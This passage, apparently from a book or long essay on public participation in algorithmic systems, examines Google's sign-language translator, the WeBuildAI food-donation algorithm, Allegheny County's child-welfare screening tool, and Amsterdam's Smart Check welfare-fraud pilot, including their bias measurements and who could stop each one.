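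Google trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. In its experiments, training on many languages together gave better results than training on one, which supports the argument for very large datasets. The model does not use glosses, and its score on a standard test of ASL translation is the highest so far. It still relies on points on the body, but these capture facial expressions as well as hands. To protect users, the phone sends only these points to Google's servers. This measure does not show whether the people in the training videos consented, and Google DeepMind did not explain in its announcement where most of the 100,000 hours came from.

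The system still makes mistakes. In one of Google's own examples, the model misread a fingerspelled word and turned a "bird of prey" into a creature that "eats grey". The most important restriction on the tool's use is in the headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*.

Deaf people were involved in this project much earlier than in most others. Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived it, Deaf partners helped collect data, and Deaf users tested it. Google also set up an advisory committee with Deaf organisations from around the world, and together they wrote a report on the system's abilities and limits. Google DeepMind says the committee directly influences its development priorities. But the announcement gives no example of a decision the committee changed and mentions no power to delay or block a release.

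## Food donations and child-welfare screening in Pittsburgh: choosing the weights or questioning the goal

The influence of participants at a Pittsburgh food charity is much easier to trace than that of Google's sign language committee, because the participants' preferences became part of the program.

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can give it away, such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers drive it there. At the time of the project, employees called dispatchers chose a recipient for every donation, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often picked whoever was convenient or came to mind, so a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly.

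Favouring poor neighbourhoods for the sake of fairness could mean longer drives for volunteers. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so a program that kept trips short would tend to send food to places that needed it less. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with people connected to the charity to decide how much each consideration should count.

### How a person's preferences became a model

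The researchers began by choosing the factors that the program could take into account. They drew on their own earlier interviews about fair donations and kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. There were eight:

- travel time
- the number of people a recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's income
- its poverty rate
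- the time since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in three months
- whether the food was of a common or an uncommon type

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might have prompted prejudice about who would eat the food.

Participants then compared pairs of made-up recipients on a web page and chose which should get the donation. For example, one recipient might be 10 minutes away in a fairly well-off area and the other 35 minutes away in an area where half the residents were poor. In the first session, each person answered 40 to 50 of these questions and explained their thinking aloud.

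From these answers the researchers fitted a model of each person's preferences, which gives any possible recipient a score:

score = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + wn × fn

Each f is the value of a factor, such as the poverty rate, and each w is the weight this person gives it. Someone who keeps choosing the poorer neighbourhood ends up with a large weight on poverty. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model allows for some random variation in their choices. The further apart two scores are, the more likely the person is to choose the option with the higher score. A computer adjusted the weights to fit the person's answers as closely as possible.

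In another session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points each factor should earn. They later answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test the handwritten rule against the fitted model. The 15 people who finished every session saw the two side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 with complete results, the fitted models correctly predicted 83 per cent of the new answers on average, compared with 78 per cent for the handwritten rules.

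The director of a shelter and food pantry kept a handwritten rule that predicted 76 per cent of the answers, even though the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He did so because he thought policy should follow from principles, not from a series of individual cases.

The way people were asked also affected what they seemed to want. One employee's handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers to the paired questions favoured short journeys, because the pairs made her think about daily operations. She chose the model built from her paired answers because it was closer to what mattered in practice. Asking the same people in a different way could have produced a different algorithm.

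### Adding up the rankings

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the recipients that could take it. The researchers combined these rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points based on position. With m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points from each model that ranks it there. If there are four recipients, first place is worth three points and last place zero. The recipient with the most points goes to the top of the list.

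The following example is invented. Three models, for a member of staff, a pantry worker and a volunteer, rank four possible recipients.

| Recipient | Points from staff model | Points from pantry model | Points from volunteer model | Total with equal weights | Total if staff count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | **12** |
| Shelter | 2 | 3 | 2 | **7** | 11 |
| After-school club | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
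| Clinic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the shelter wins. Only one model ranks it first, but none ranks it lower than second. If the staff model counts three times, the church wins by a point, even though nobody's view of the recipients has changed.

The weights of the groups therefore mattered a great deal, and Lee and colleagues let the participants choose these too. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Their reason for favouring the staff was that they ran the service and knew the whole of it. (In the invented example, weights of 46, 24 and 19 would also make the church win, by 205 points to 202.)

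The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. Three employees and eight representatives of recipient organisations took part, so each employee had about 15 of the 100 votes and each representative had three.

Participants might have given false answers to help their own organisation. Lee and colleagues thought this unlikely to work, because a single model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee.

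The program showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with their points and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher chose where to send the food. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement, because a person might know things that the data left out. But their votes therefore determined only the order of the list, and staff could pass over the recipient at the top. One employee said she might use the groups' rankings as a tiebreaker between two similar organisations.

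### Results in simulation and in interviews

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity handled between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
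| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter trips. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food being donated, but it could not show whether a volunteer would have accepted each trip.

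It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation, because the researchers did not compare the participants' algorithm with one designed by engineers alone. When they picked recipients at random, the Gini index fell to 32, so a good part of the gain in equality may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. However, the participants' models favoured poorer areas, which random choice did not.

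In interviews, every participant said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to several groups had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm. Eight viewed the charity more positively or had more sympathy for it, in some cases because they had found the choices hard. A volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help came to trust it "wholeheartedly". The staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, learned that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. Employees also found that they disagreed with one another about poverty and about whether large or medium-sized organisations should come first.

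One volunteer, by contrast, lost trust in the charity when she saw that the staff gave less weight to poverty, income and access to food than she did. Seeing how others had voted gave her a specific reason to change her view, which a general assurance of fairness would not have done. The more favourable reactions are harder to interpret, because the researchers asking the questions had also built the system, and there was no comparison group of people who had used it without helping to design it. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

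Lee and colleagues had not yet tried the algorithm in daily use but planned to do so next. The charity has continued to work with AI researchers. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model that helps the charity sort and act on volunteer feedback.

### What the participants could not choose

Before the participants met, the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. Participants could say how much weight to give poverty relative to distance, but their task did not include comparing an algorithm with hiring another dispatcher or keeping a simple rota. The researchers had also chosen the factors, although they based them on what stakeholders had told them earlier.

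They also decided who counted as a stakeholder. The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, with a couple who took part together counted as one. The employees were the only staff who oversaw the matching of donations, and the others had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white. Of the 16 who gave details about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

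The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and staff at the pantries and shelters represented them. Lee and colleagues left them out mainly because the charity had no contact details for them and most of them knew nothing about how the food reached them. The first reason was a real obstacle, though the recipient organisations might have passed on an invitation. The second is weaker, because donors also had little to do with the food after it left their premises and still got 11 per cent of the votes. None of the eight factors measures whether people wanted the food or could cook it, and the people eating it would have been the most likely to raise this. The researchers acknowledged the gap and planned to include the people who eat the food in a later version.

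Participation still had some meaning despite these limits, because the charity's aim of feeding people was not in serious dispute and someone had to decide where each carload went. Choosing the weights gives participants a much smaller share of power when people disagree about whether the service should act at all.

### A score for reports of child neglect

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. State law requires an investigation when somebody reports child abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate reports of a less immediate risk, such as neglect. These less urgent reports made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 it received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

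A call screener takes the report and looks up the people in the household. The program then gives each child a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The program uses county records, including earlier reports, mental health and drug treatment, public benefits and county jail bookings. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

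The food charity's models learned from people's views of what should happen. The county's designers built theirs from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, by finding which details were associated with a child's later removal from home. Nobody's opinion about families enters the calculation directly, but if courts and caseworkers were too quick to remove children from poor families, a model that predicted their decisions well would give those families high scores.

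County officials had to decide how to act on the scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the current rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 is in the home, the computer selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can overrule either default and regularly do. Under the tool's first version, they declined to investigate more than a third of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation.

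These thresholds determine how many needless investigations the county will accept to avoid missing a child in danger. Parents could have voted on them, much as the food charity's participants voted on their weights. Instead, the department's leaders set the rules, with some input from staff.

The county did consult the public. It held three early meetings with outside organisations and funders, then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings on the work so far, the timetable and the results. The department wrote that this feedback had influenced the project throughout, but gave no example in its answer about community involvement. The main goal was already in place by the time of these meetings, since the county had asked for bids to build "predictive analytics" in 2014.

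### Workshops on whether to predict at all

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether agencies should use such tools. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen described themselves as parents affected by the child-welfare system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work; some were in both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so the workshops provide evidence about this kind of tool but not about opinion in Pittsburgh.

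Each workshop had four to seven participants. The researchers explained for ten minutes how predictive tools work, then led an hour-long discussion of the tools and of what an ideal system for protecting children would look like. In the last 20 minutes, participants wrote down ideas for changing the tools or the system. Two workshops were for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped run them.

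Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about whether the tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed that they would and five agreed. Only one person trusted agencies to make unbiased decisions. These figures do not represent parents or caseworkers in general, partly because 13 people joined through the parents' organisation. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Many said that agencies investigated families who needed help. One mother's call to a domestic violence hotline led to an investigation and the removal of her child. Some workers feared being blamed if they disagreed with a score and a child died.

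Participants often suggested using the data to judge the system instead of the parents. The head of a private agency, who had been in foster care, argued that if a family had six past cases, the authorities had failed to help it six times. Participants wanted to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services, and to help parents challenge false claims in their own cases. Two suggested a tool for teachers and others legally required to report suspected neglect. It would show them when not to report a family and where to send the family for help.

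Others proposed using predictions to offer childcare, housing or medical services. This worried some of the same people, because families that use more public services come into contact with more people who might report them.

Many of the proposals needed little or no technology, such as smaller caseloads, better pay and training for workers, team decisions, and changes to the reporting laws. Several people wanted agencies to give families the money spent on prediction. Allegheny County's tool had cost $1,185,424 to develop, about a third of it for outside evaluations. Excluding running costs, that is roughly $100 for each 2017 report that the county could choose whether to investigate, so giving it to families would not have helped them much. The argument for giving families the money is stronger when applied to the whole child-welfare budget.

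Participants disagreed about how much to change the child-welfare system. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in child welfare, thought it would be best to abolish the system and start again. Several parents who were very critical of the system preferred to shrink and reform it. One parent wanted a reformed system without predictive tools, while two of the workers wanted to abolish the system but keep the tools. If agencies kept using predictions, participants wanted strict limits on what they were used for, regular checks for racial bias, no use of postcodes or demographic data, and more control for affected families.

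Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive tools in child welfare. The workshops gave good reason to think that agencies had framed the problem too narrowly, but they did not show that the alternatives would work better when a call comes in. Better housing policy might reduce the number of calls, but a screener would still have to decide which of the rest to investigate.

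No agency had to respond to any of this. The researchers had worked independently so that they could ask whether the tools should exist, and they accepted that this gave agencies no reason to listen. They judged that the study ranked high on Arnstein's ladder because its question was broad, but that it may have given participants less power than earlier studies run with agencies, which had asked only about design details. As Arnstein described the ladder, a broad question alone does not raise a project above tokenism. Working with the authorities does not guarantee this either, since Amsterdam went ahead with a welfare-fraud algorithm despite advice to stop.

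Some participants suspected that the study would help proponents of predictive tools. One lawyer speculated that the tools' inventors were running it to learn how to answer objections. The researchers had explained that no agency funded or directed the work, but they thought the suspicion was reasonable given earlier research in the field. One of the researchers, Alexandra Chouldechova, had written a paper on the Allegheny tool with Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that designed it.

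Organised opposition can have more effect than a workshop. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system.

### The county's case for the tool

The county's strongest argument is that screeners made serious mistakes without the tool. They investigated 48 per cent of the reports that the tool would have put in its lowest-risk group, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to a child's removal within two years. They also declined to investigate one in four of the children it would have put in the highest-risk group, and nine in ten of those children were reported again. According to the public broadcaster WITF (2021), Erin Dalton, the department's director, said that reviews of serious cases often turned up an earlier call that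 staff had screened out.

The department also argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities. Before the tool was introduced, the county's investigation rate in the highest-risk group was 10.6 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Afterwards the gap was 1.8 points. Two of the tool's designers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, co-wrote the study that produced this estimate, but a Stanford University team that the county hired to evaluate the tool also found a smaller gap. Across all the reports where the county could choose whether to investigate, the gap fell by 32 per cent in Stanford's evaluation and by 46 per cent in the designers' study.

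Other results were less favourable. Stanford's first evaluation found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the tool's aims. With only 11 screeners, though, it could have detected only a very large change. Families the county decided not to investigate were as likely as before to be reported again. The tool did not increase the overall number of investigations, which partly answers the fear that it would widen surveillance.

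Screeners do not always follow the score. In the first year, a fault caused the program to display some wrong scores, and researchers found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. Critics and supporters may both overestimate how much such scores affect decisions.

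The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied to Stapleton and colleagues in its 2024 paper. It said that the participants' concerns did not appear justified, that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of the comments were about child welfare in general. The point about evidence is fair, and some participants might have changed their minds if they had seen it. But a smaller gap between Black and white families would not resolve the objection of a parent who thinks the county should investigate far fewer families of any race. The department called transparency the most important principle in introducing technology, but the workshop participants had asked for a share in the decisions.

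The county's screeners had little say either. The same paper cites interviews in which they said that they did not know how the program weighted its data, that they felt some pressure to follow it, and that the department discounted their feedback. At the food charity, by contrast, staff had the largest share of the votes.

The researchers excluded anyone under 18 from the workshops and recruited few people who had grown up in foster care. A child whom the county leaves in a dangerous home has as much at stake as a parent it investigates without good reason, and the county can fairly say its tool is meant for that child. Adults who grew up in the system could take part, so officials need not be the only ones who speak for children.

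Disabled parents have also objected to the tool. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Lauren and Andrew Hackney, whose baby the county removed, asked whether their disabilities had influenced the decision. She has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and he has lasting damage from a stroke. Investigators never see the score, so the tool could have affected whether an investigation began but not what the investigators found. According to HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses human rights data and examined the tool with the ACLU, both the ACLU and the US Justice Department were concerned that it was "forever flagging" disabled parents. In their own analysis, HRDAG and the ACLU objected that some of the tool's predictors in effect cast permanent suspicion. Several people filed civil rights complaints in 2022, and according to an Associated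 Press report in Fortune (2023), the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool.

The county was still using the screening tool in October 2026 and has advised other places considering similar systems. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The department's 2024 paper is more precise about what the model predicts, which is removal by a judge. Harm and removal are related. In an early check, children with the highest score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to go to hospital with a self-inflicted injury, though such injuries were rare in both groups. But many workshop participants believed that agencies also remove children because their parents are poor, and the score counts those removals like any others.

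## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm: advice to stop that did not bind

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam were better placed than the parents in the child-welfare workshops, because the city had a standing council to advise it on welfare. In March 2022 that council told the city to stop work on Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), an algorithm for deciding which applications for social assistance to investigate. The city changed some details and continued the project, then ended it twenty months later for other reasons.

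### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send it to the investigations department if it looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank records, call the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, which may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

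The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants and find real problems in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document the city predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

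Officials also knew that such projects had gone badly elsewhere in the Netherlands. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over this in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. The city meant Smart Check to be the fair alternative, but the city's welfare recipients had good reason to be suspicious of another algorithm.

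### Three meetings and a letter

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on work and welfare whether or not the city asked. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began.

According to the city's own account in Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), staff explained the algorithm's purpose, the data it used, their analysis of its bias and how it would change caseworkers' jobs. Members asked questions, then took time to deliberate before giving formal advice.

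The presentation did not persuade the members. Anke van der Vliet, who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, recalled that everyone on the council was against the idea. They wanted to know whether it would help or harm them, and two more meetings did not reassure them. The city accepted part of their criticism. It reduced the number of variables in the model and removed some that could introduce bias, including age.

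After six months the council stopped taking part. It wrote to the city in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam lists three objections:

- The algorithm had bias built into it, for example because it treated year of birth as a sign of possible fraud.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications, which the members called disproportionate.
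- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Engineers could at least partly address the first objection by deleting variables. The second and third were about whether the city should use such an algorithm at all.

The members argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city later ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a pilot. If the members' figure held for the pilot, about 48 of those applications were fraudulent, and the city scored some 32 honest applicants for every dishonest one.

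When fraud is this rare, even a fairly accurate model flags mostly innocent people. With hypothetical error rates, a model that catches 80 per cent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones would flag about 38 fraudulent and 155 honest applications out of 1,600.

The city could have pointed out that caseworkers already read every application, so the algorithm would not subject anyone to a check they would otherwise have avoided. It could also have pointed out that it was looking for honest mistakes too, which the 3 per cent figure excludes. These points weaken the members' argument but do not refute it, because the city still had to show that scoring everyone would do more good than the existing checks.

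The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. With their approval, the city went on to test the model, against the advice of welfare recipients' representatives.

### How the model worked and whom it wrongly flagged

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which essentially calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity.

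Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which kinds of applications investigators had faulted. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, saw a risk that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that its members cheat more often.

Lighthouse Reports examined the model and found another weakness. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but in their ordinary work caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that staff had to use their own judgement when applying the label.

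In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases to see whether the model was right, and the applicants faced no consequences. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

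These comparisons depend on what counts as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model flagged correctly, FP the number it flagged wrongly, and TN the number it correctly did not flag.

| Question | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
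| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | FP / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. On the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants. If groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating, no model that ever flags people wrongly can treat them equally on all four measures.

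The city chose the second measure because officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm. This was a choice about values, much like the one participants at the Pittsburgh food charity made when they set their weights. Benefit recipients know what an investigation is like and could have helped make the decision.

To correct the bias, the analysts gave some training cases more weight than others, which is roughly like including those cases more than once. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not, they did the reverse. The new version wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The city's tests also suggested it was 20 per cent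 more accurate than caseworkers.

But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. The first version had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew after the change. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He thought the problems with using the algorithm on real people were "unfixable".

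### The pilot

The city tried the corrected model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. (City documents date the pilot from April to July or August, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) The model flagged applications for investigation, and this time real investigations followed. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, the city explained that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

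The city also wrote there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. Those claims came from tests before the pilot. Once the model was in use, its bias reversed. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

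The city and the journalists disagree about whether the model did better than caseworkers. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and no more effective than the caseworkers. In its detailed analysis, Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, while the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed.

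The journalists' version is better supported. They published their data, which the city supplied by running their tests on its records, whereas Open Research Amsterdam gives no figures for the improvement. But neither side had a very good comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. According to the joint investigation, however, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If so, a direct comparison should have been possible.

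Part of the failure was probably easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports thought the city had set the threshold for a flag too low, a likely mistake with a model trained on data full of suspicious cases. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and nobody could be sure that correcting the model again would not introduce a new bias.

### Who could stop it

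Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team still wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the pilot. He argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

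The decision was up to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs and the member of the city's executive in charge of welfare. In late November he told the elected city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later added a political reason, saying that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

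Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the model worked, and held it with officials in March 2024. On 17 April, council members agreed with the alderman's decision to end Smart Check. Elected politicians could therefore stop it, but they had learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a GroenLinks council member, felt that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

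The Participation Council could end only its own involvement. It did so in 2022, and the project continued without it. On 24 January 2024, the city council withdrew the ordinance that had set up the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so the body no longer existed by the April vote. It had asked for the project to end, but it could not respond to the final evaluation. The timing alone does not show that the withdrawal had anything to do with Smart Check.

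Amsterdam has since replaced the Participation Council with a new advisory council. An amendment set a target of at least six members who are welfare clients or represent them (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The executive chooses half the members of the committee that nominates new council members, and former members of the Participation Council may not join (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This bar may be meant to bring in new people, but it also keeps out members who remember how the city handled the last advice.

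### What the city learned, and from whom

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that its members were afraid of another scandal. Others working on such systems in the Netherlands have made similar complaints. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) reports interviews about 11 AI projects, nearly all for public bodies. It quotes a manager who found consultation with a citizen council "usually conflict-based", and an adviser who said citizens had given "a general no to technology".

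He may well have been right that no version would have satisfied the members. But their letter gave specific reasons that anyone could check, and their fear of discrimination proved justified, even though the groups the pilot wrongly flagged were not the ones people expected after earlier scandals. Advisers who would object to any version of a system may still be giving good advice about whether to build it.

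Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Living costs had risen faster than benefits. Recipients had to document every change that might affect their entitlement and felt the city distrusted them. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that an algorithm would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied.

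The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that the total was uncertain because its own staff had done much of the work. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more people to keep in personal contact with residents, though it would have funded only a modest programme. If the model had worked, the city's predicted savings would have covered its cost in about three months, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely success was in 2019.

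Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made the best argument against treating the end of Smart Check as a victory for fairness. The city went back to using caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals in its own tests. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

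Berkers's point supports fixing the old process more than reviving the model. But without Smart Check, the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias, and if it had followed the council's advice in March 2022, the work would have ended before the first full test.

People outside the city also draw different lessons. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has reviewed algorithms for ministries, accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, including a requirement to avoid characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International wants a ban, and in June 2026 it called on governments to stop using algorithms for risk profiling immediately, without waiting for a law (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again but was still thinking about what it had learned.

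### Details changed and the goal did not

Smart Check's consultation was tokenism in Arnstein's sense, because nothing obliged the city to follow the members' advice. It was still a fairly good consultation. The members had time, explanations and a standing right to give advice, and their advice changed the model used in the pilot. But the officials only dropped some variables and went ahead with the pilot, whereas the planners in Arnstein's Denver example gave up their original idea.

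Open Research Amsterdam gives the process more credit, saying that citizen participation "played a crucial role" and that the city council's concerns at the end reflected those of the Participation Council. Both councils were concerned about discrimination, and the letter may have made officials more careful about it. But the team already knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. If the pilot had treated every group equally, the city would have had no reason to stop under its own test, even though the members' objection to scoring everyone for the sake of a few would have remained unanswered. On a separate page of examples, Open Research Amsterdam credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm but does not mention its advice to stop.

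The city could fairly say that 15 advisers should not overrule an alderman who answers to an elected council. That defence would be stronger if council members had considered the advice before the pilot, but when they first heard of the pilot, the letter was already a year old and the model was ready.

Residents seem to care more about whether the city uses an algorithm than about how it designs one. During the pilot year, the city surveyed members of an existing panel for Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. The sample was small, with 99 respondents. Of these, 64 per cent wanted a say in whether the city uses an algorithm, and 43 per cent wanted to give input on design. One respondent thought such decisions belonged to the municipal council. Forty per cent did not feel at all able to give input, and 94 per cent had never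 heard of the public register.

In July 2024 Amsterdam adopted a rule requiring the responsible part of the city government to write a plan at the start of a policy or project that states whether and how residents will take part (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). In an explanatory note that September, the city described participation as a larger or smaller shift of control, and therefore as a political judgement (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under this rule the Participation Council might have heard about Smart Check in 2019 instead of 2021, but officials would still have decided how much control to give it.

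## Public input into large language models

Amsterdam's advisers knew what Smart Check was for, whose applications it would score and which alderman could stop it. People have much less information when they advise on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model is trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict text. The same model may explain homework to one person, summarise another's medical notes and draft a third's job application. Nobody can list everyone it will affect, and the company that trains it decides how it should behave.

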